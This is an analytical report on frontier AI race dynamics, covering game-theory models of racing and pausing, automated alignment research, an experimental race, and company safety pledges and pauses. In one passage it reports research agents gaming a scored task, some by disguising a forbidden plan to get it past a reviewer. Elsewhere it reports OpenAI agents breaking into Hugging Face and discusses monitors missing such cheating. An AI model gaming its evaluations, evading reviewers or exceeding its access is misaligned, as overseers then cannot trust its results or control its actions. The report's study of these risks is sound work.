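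Only the developer has everything needed for such a study, and OpenAI will show the assessors just part of it. The company may ask them to remove confidential evidence from their reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish claims based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Other scientists may therefore be able to read the conclusion but not repeat the work.

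### Years of study against months of lead

Nobody has added up the time each of these steps would need, and the available estimates are judgements about the whole problem. Amodei, for example, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He worried in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, the industry needs more time than it will get at its present speed.

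Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even after allowing for the companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI.

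Part of the gap comes from their different targets. A risk can fall a great deal and still be far from very small, so a year or two might achieve what Amodei describes without coming near Lifland's standard. They also disagree about how to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would require an international agreement, but he reads Amodei's later essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could probably be enough. Neither supports his figure by listing the experiments needed and how long each would take, so both figures should be treated as very uncertain.

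For a single developer, the choice between Amodei's and Lifland's estimates hardly matters, because even one extra year is too long. ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead over China was six to seven months, and leads between American companies may be shorter still. Anthropic hopes tighter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would roughly cover Amodei's estimate, but only if the American companies all slowed down together, and it would not cover Lifland's.

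A developer can still fit a few weeks of checks on each model inside its lead. Those checks are useful, and they caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. But they only reveal faults that researchers already know how to find. Researchers need the extra years to learn how to find other faults and how to build models without them. To make room for that work, developers have to either slow down together or find a way to do the research much faster.

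### Letting AI do the research

Anthropic is trying the faster way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems to fix in small, publicly available models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

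For each problem, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents shared their findings.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed:

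fraction closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of the gap on one and 25% on the other gives √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. Closing 90% on one and nothing on the other gives zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. It also couldn't see the test questions, copy answers from a stronger model, or win with a method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

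The agents improved the models on all ten problems. Their top methods also worked on a hidden benchmark for every problem, and the methods chosen for further testing carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods usually still worked when tested with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because only the agents could learn from each attempt and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. They suggest that people should choose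 what to measure, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine those methods.

A second experiment was closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix the ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could create training data but not invent new training methods, a limit meant to keep the task small. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

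That is impressive for around 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to improve its Petri score, whereas the agents in the main experiment had not practised for Petri. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence of better behaviour in general. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would often do next.

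The obvious objection to using AI agents for this research is that they are the systems under suspicion. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the paper reports came from this cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and the reviewer that confirmed each case was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. A different company's model might make a better reviewer, though Gong and colleagues warn that evaluators trained on similar data can have the same blind spots.

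In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if the agents never tried to deceive anyone. They separate tasks with clear answers from "fuzzy" ones on which experts may disagree. On some fuzzy tasks, people are systematically wrong. If people train agents to produce research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Deciding whether a whole body of evidence shows that the next model is safe is a fuzzy task.

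Suppose ten studies find no sign that a model is secretly working against its developers, and each would have missed a dangerous model half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all ten would miss the danger if it were wrong. The chance that they all miss it rises to about 5%, about fifty times higher, even though no one made a mistake in any single study. AI agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce more studies than anyone has time to compare.

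In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, each generation of agents also supplies the evidence that the next is safe. If a dangerous model were approved by mistake early on, it would work on all the later ones. Most sciences eventually correct their errors by trying things and seeing what happens. OpenAI did this on a small scale when internal use revealed faults that its tests had missed. This method works while failures are visible and small enough to survive, which may not be true of a much more capable system's failures.

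The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that benchmarks can measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating the rest. So the time that agents can save depends on how much of the work is measurable. If half of the work is measurable and agents do that half ten times as fast, one year of study shrinks to about 6.6 months and two years to about 13. On ChinaTalk's estimate, the shorter study would use up the whole American lead, and the longer one would need a lead twice as long.

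The same agents can also work on capabilities, where a benchmark usually shows within hours whether an idea has worked. Chen and colleagues expect the remaining alignment failures to need longer and more expensive experiments, because some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, even with AI working on both.

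## The race as a game

A developer that gives up speed for safety can't be sure that its rivals will do the same, and whether the sacrifice is worth making usually depends on what they do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. An economist writes down what the players can do and how much they value each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. The payoffs in these models are invented, so the models aren't suitable for predicting what OpenAI or Anthropic will do, but they help work out what would have to be true for restraint to last.

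### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race in which teams gain speed by skimping on precautions. Several later models build on theirs, which uses these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
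- s is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When μ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so taking fewer precautions is the best way to win.

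Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) The teams then all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The cost is an extra risk of ε, which matters only in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

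se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team with more competitors has less reason to be careful, because its precautions matter only if it wins, and it is less likely to win. If skill counts for twice as much (μ = 2), two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity, e, has the same effect as doubling μ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, which lowers n, and building trust or sharing discoveries, which lowers e.

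### When knowing more makes things worse

In this model, teams usually behave worse when they know their position in the race. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

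A team that knows only its own capability c chooses s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. With two teams this is c/2, so a team at the top of the capability range takes every precaution, while a team a quarter of the way up chooses s = 0.25. The weaker team will win only if its rival is weaker still, so it has little to lose by taking few precautions.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of only 0.3, and if the top two teams are level, neither takes any precautions. This is close to the study-time inequality, since the leader's lead limits how much care it can take.

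Ignorance is safest because every team thinks it has a fair chance of winning, and so wants the winning project to go well. The order of the other two cases can change. If two teams dislike each other less (e = 0.5) and skill matters little (μ = 0.5), the risk is 67% with public information and 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model of two states, the chance that state i beats state j is

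1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

where k is a state's score, exp is the exponential function, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a higher score wins. Suppose that two states are level and one gives up half of its precautions, which adds 0.5 to its score. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if m is 1, but to 95% if m is 6. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

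Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, a small lead isn't worth much risk, and the states benefit from learning when they are too far apart to bother racing. Knowing nobody's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm that secrecy can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik illustrates the opposite case. The satellite was public proof that the Soviet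 Union was slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own within four months. Historical cases chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it, but these two show that either concealing or revealing a capability can provoke a race.

Another change to the model, allowing the loser's work to cause a disaster too, increases the danger. Both sides take less care because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This assumption fits AI companies better than the original one, since a company in second place can also lose control of its AI.

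In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model players who learn over time. Each can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to win uses the technology without waiting while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, whereas the opposite holds in Armstrong's model when information is public.

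They also find that making a technology safer can backfire. Suppose a developer is using a cautious version of a system, which has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, because the most powerful version has a 20% chance. Safety researchers then halve the risk of the powerful version, and the developer switches to it. This raises the risk of a disaster from 5% to 10%.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

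Armstrong's teams each make one choice and can't respond to each other, but companies that build a series of models can watch their rivals and speed up or slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such companies would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or risk per unit of time, is either constant or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold.

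Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

Here α (alpha) is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β (beta) is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and development itself costs nothing.

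If two level firms start on the threshold, they can pace by moving along it together at speed g, or they can race forever. For each firm, as a multiple of its starting rate of profit, these are worth

pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + h)

where h is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is worth under the real, possibly changing one.

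Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster, by (1 − g)(α − β), but h acts as an extra discount on their expected future profits. Pacing is therefore worth more to both firms than racing when h is above (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows from 1 to g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. In a joint slowdown, the rival's slower pace would offset (1 − g)β of this loss, but if the rival races, nothing offsets it. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only when h is above (1 − g)α.

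The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing forever.
- If h is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is widest when a rival's progress hurts most.

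In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and h is 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are possible. Pacing is worth 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1 ÷ 2.9, or 0.3448.

Now suppose that one firm is on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. The leader slows to 0.5 until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time, and then races. It earns 0.1504 during the slowdown, and discounting reduces the value of everything after that to 0.5488 of what it would be now:

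0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396

That is slightly less than the 0.3448 the leader would get by racing from the start, so it races. But if the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would be worth 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.40, or about 0.37, and the leader would slow down.

The table repeats the calculation for a hazard in each region.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone, then races | Possible equilibrium |
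|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | 0.327 | Pacing |

In the top row, a constant hazard of 0.4 gives racing firms a 33% chance of disaster in each unit of time, and disaster is certain if they race forever. They race anyway because they value the extra profit they expect before the disaster more than the years they expect to lose. The model includes only the firms' own losses, not the harm to anyone else.

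### Why neither firm can slow down alone

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would choose joint pacing over a joint race. But if two firms are level and only one slows down, the other moves the frontier above the threshold just as fast as before, so the danger is the same and the slower firm earns less. With a constant hazard, permanently slowing to 0.5 against a racer would be worth about 0.26, compared with 0.345 from racing.

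*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who seem to see themselves in this position. When someone at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would call for a pause provided all his rivals were certain to join in, he answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers fit the middle region, though an executive gives up nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did.

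If the firms can respond to the whole history of the race, a threat can keep them both at the slower pace. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either ever speeds up, both race forever. The threat is credible in the middle region because racing is an equilibrium there, so neither firm would want to slow down once both were racing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

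A reward might work as well as a threat. In *The IAEA Solution*, another model of a technology race, the laggard sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries, and both sides keep the bargain without an outside enforcer.

Faster safety research helps too. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes the race less dangerous and reduces what a firm gives up by moving at a safe speed. The second effect is stronger in the model, though under some kinds of risk a racing equilibrium remains even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing.

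The firms can also act too late. If the frontier is already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety research to catch up, losing growth and remaining in some danger in the meantime. In the same example with a constant hazard, waiting beats racing only if the wait would be shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If the firms have raced for so long that the wait would be longer than that, both would rather keep racing.

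### How secrecy weakens restraint

The threat to race works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Frontier developers use their models internally before releasing them, so a firm that had promised to pace itself could race in private for a while.

Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until the model is released, the rival can't see it and it produces neither profit nor danger. A cheating firm races from the start, while its rival keeps pacing until the first of the faster models comes out. By then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both race from then on.

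With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, cheating is worth

(1 − x)/2.4 + x/2.9, where x = exp(−2.4L)

For a lag of 0.3, this comes to 0.382, less than the 0.40 from pacing, so the firms keep their promise. For a lag of 1, it comes to 0.410, and they cheat. The two payoffs are equal at a lag of about 0.61, which the paper calls L*, and in this example joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than that. When h is below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the lag is. When h is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag.

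The figure of 0.61 can't sensibly be converted into weeks. At an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, one unit of model time would last 30 years, and L* would be about 18 years. But racing would then raise a firm's profits by less than 7% a year before counting the rival's progress, a rate far too slow for this industry. The example shows that a limit exists, but nobody has measured it for real companies.

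Careful testing before release can make the problem worse. If a company spends three more months testing a model that its own researchers are already using, customers are safer, but rivals have to wait three more months to see what it can do. Unless someone reports on the internal model in the meantime, a long release review could make an agreement to pace harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress. (How far anyone could verify such reports is a separate problem.)

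*Racing to Ruin* examines a harsher choice, in which each firm can only keep developing or stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will develop AI. If that news takes too long to arrive on average, it becomes an equilibrium for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues, until its rival finds out and stops too.

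The result also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that will never stop racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms might stop at once or might never stop. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If detection becomes faster still, stopping first becomes attractive again, since the rival will follow almost immediately. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even if a large one would help.

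This seems to contradict Armstrong's model, in which information usually makes things worse. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are and then choose once how much risk to take to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use information to enforce a promise because they can respond if it is broken. Evaluators may be able to get some of this benefit without the harm in Armstrong's model by reporting whether a company has stayed within an agreed pace, but not how close it is to its rivals.

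### Changing the assumptions

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes two firms, safety research whose speed they can't affect, no feedback from AI to AI research, and no prize that only the winner gets. Relaxing these assumptions would change the result. The paper doesn't establish the direction of each change, so this report infers it, with some guidance from other models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs competing for a commercial prize while AI speeds up their research. The race starts with the first AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By then, research is ten times as productive with the same computing power. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to improving capabilities, while safety research gets a fixed 5%.

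| Situation | Share spent on capabilities | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule adding at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule is the shared speed that maximises the labs' total payoff. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then tuned the model so that three labs would race at exactly that speed. The table is therefore not evidence that a real race would take 18 months or be that dangerous. It is more useful for seeing how the outcome changes with the conditions.

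A racing lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π (pi) is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ (kappa) is how strongly arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is about 0.083. Under a common rule it is just r, or 0.0025. A racing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety from a month's delay, because it counts only a third of the danger that it creates and because waiting could cost it the prize.

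**Having more than two firms** would probably make racing more likely, because each firm would bear a smaller share of the danger it creates and any one of them could break an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms in a large enough field race even though achieving AGI has negative value for them on average. But Armstrong and colleagues found cases in which more teams made the race safer, and Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their limit on how far firms go would still hold with more firms if everyone could see everything immediately. The number of firms may matter most when they can hide what they are doing.

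**Letting firms affect safety research** could make pacing more or less attractive. If a firm that slowed down moved its researchers and chips to safety, the threshold would rise faster and pacing would become more attractive. But if alignment research depended on having the newest AI, as it might if agents did most of it, slowing down would also slow the threshold's rise. The first effect would probably be stronger for a while, because a firm that pauses keeps the models it already has. But more safety research alone would not stop the race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs spend 75% of their computing power on capabilities instead of 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would have fallen further if the labs had kept spending 50% on capabilities.

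**Self-improvement feedback** would probably make secret cheating more tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats gains a fixed lead, and its hidden model earns nothing until release. A real developer could immediately use the hidden model to help build the next one, so its capability lead might keep growing even after the rival found out. That would shorten L*. Feedback would also push racing firms above the safety threshold faster, which raises the effective hazard and gives them more reason to pace. This second effect might be stronger if each firm could see the other's internal models, but the temptation to cheat probably outweighs it when development is secret.

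**A prize for the winner** would push firms towards racing, because they would lose much more by coming second. In Gan's baseline, arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Halving this sensitivity, κ, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. If arriving early gave no advantage, the three labs would take 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. The effect is this large partly because Gan tuned κ to produce a fast race, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

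The prize also changes the effect of openness. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the speed of the common rule. In Burtsev's simulation, by contrast, an open ecosystem moved from AGI to superintelligence fastest. Burtsev fixed the developers' effort, whereas Gan's labs choose their own and cut it when research gains them nothing. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so publication would remove only part of the incentive to race.

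Greater danger may not make developers more cautious if the prize is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, a more harmful catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players go ahead even though they expect to end up worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms slow down when the danger is high enough. A developer behaves like those firms if it believes that slowing down will make the disaster less likely. If it believes that a rival will build the system anyway, it expects to face the disaster either way, so only the prize gives it a reason to race.

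## What competition has done to developers' caution

In the models above, players work out their best move and make it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports what people did in a small experimental race.

### A race between volunteers

They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more in the round itself:

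| A player's choice | Earnings if the rival plays Safe | Earnings if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and players who were level shared it. But a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback if they had ever chosen Unsafe. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, and it reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose it in every round.

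Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, they tie, and each earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. If the other chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4, with a 10% chance of losing it all, which averages about 99.4. Taking one small risk that the rival doesn't take is therefore very tempting, even in the most dangerous version of the game.

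Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general attitudes to risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players did choose Unsafe more often in a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10%, although one caption in the paper states the reverse.

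The finding in the title came from looking afterwards for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player who had just played Safe also had about 80% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis includes each player's first choice. The same estimates show the reverse among players who had just played Unsafe, with those in front slightly more likely to play it again. The evidence for an effect of the rival's move is stronger, but that effect shrank to about 33% and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others.

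Some players may have chosen Unsafe because it carried little risk for them, rather than out of fear of losing. Setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so a player who was far behind risked almost nothing by choosing it. The weaker teams in Armstrong's model take few precautions for much the same reason.

The researchers also simulated the game with players who tend to adopt whichever strategy earns the most. When this tendency was strong, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At 90%, it was to open with Safe and then copy, which still meant answering an Unsafe move with another.

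Unlike the managers of an AI company, the volunteers in this short online game could see every choice their rival made. They also had no regulators, staff or reputation to worry about, any of which might have made them more careful. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a company that lost control of an AI could also harm everyone else, so it has less reason to be careful than the volunteers had. The experiment is modest evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. Companies' promises and actions are better evidence of how companies behave.

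### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy that, whatever its rivals did, it would not release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. According to TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

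In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It will now hold back a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which relies on reporting by Axios. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it wrote that a company pausing alone would mostly change which company leads.

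In terms of the study-time inequality, Anthropic now promises careful study only while L is large, which is when it gives up least by keeping the promise. The promise lapses once a rival has caught up, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself decides when that has happened. A rival may already have caught up, since Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

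One reasonable defence of the change is that an honest conditional promise may be better than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure. But Amodei also wanted the old promise to influence other companies, and the new one is much less useful for that. If two companies are level and both adopt it, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause.

The rewrite removed an obligation, but Anthropic could still choose to slow down, and it did so later in the year.

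### The researchers who left

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. He announced on 9 September that he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to help develop superintelligence, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, pregătit să tragă frâna dezvoltării IA*. The next day, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publicly raised worries about the pace of development and called for more transparency, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

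A resignation is stronger evidence of worry than a speech, because the person gives up a sought-after job. Still, these are three people, and Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. People who share Coxon's fears may also stay, as Hubinger did while publicly agreeing with him that AI could kill everyone. So the number of resignations is a poor measure of how many employees are worried.

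A related complaint is that the companies invest too little in safety. Anthropic has given one of the few figures on this. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). That is close to the 5% Gan assumed for racing labs. The figure leaves out the time of safety staff, many of whom do work that depends more on people and ideas than on chips, and one week may not be typical.

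In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other labs, though he acknowledged that some might refuse. In 2023 he had publicly rejected a widely signed letter calling for a pause. Coxon's posts may have helped change his mind, but Exame reports that Altman had already talked to White House officials in July about the industry's pace. Resignations could also make a company less cautious, since it loses some of the people most likely to object.

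### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's first costly delay came in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees and had just finished training the first Claude. Amodei decided to keep testing the model instead of releasing it, partly because he feared setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told the magazine, but he added that it was not clear-cut.

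In the first half of 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, then its most powerful model, from the public, and later released it, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's own researchers did not have to wait for the release. In March they were already estimating how much more they could do with a preview of the model. Whatever its effect on public safety, the delay did not keep Mythos from the people building its successor.

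At the start of June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was proposing to slow down by itself. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option of a slowdown or a temporary pause, and said it would help build the systems needed for a credible one. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within three months, both companies had paused some of their training.

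On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI said it was pausing because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early results suggested that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classifies as "Critical". OpenAI used the time to tighten security in its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

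OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing Astra six days later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the pause with Meta's acceleration.

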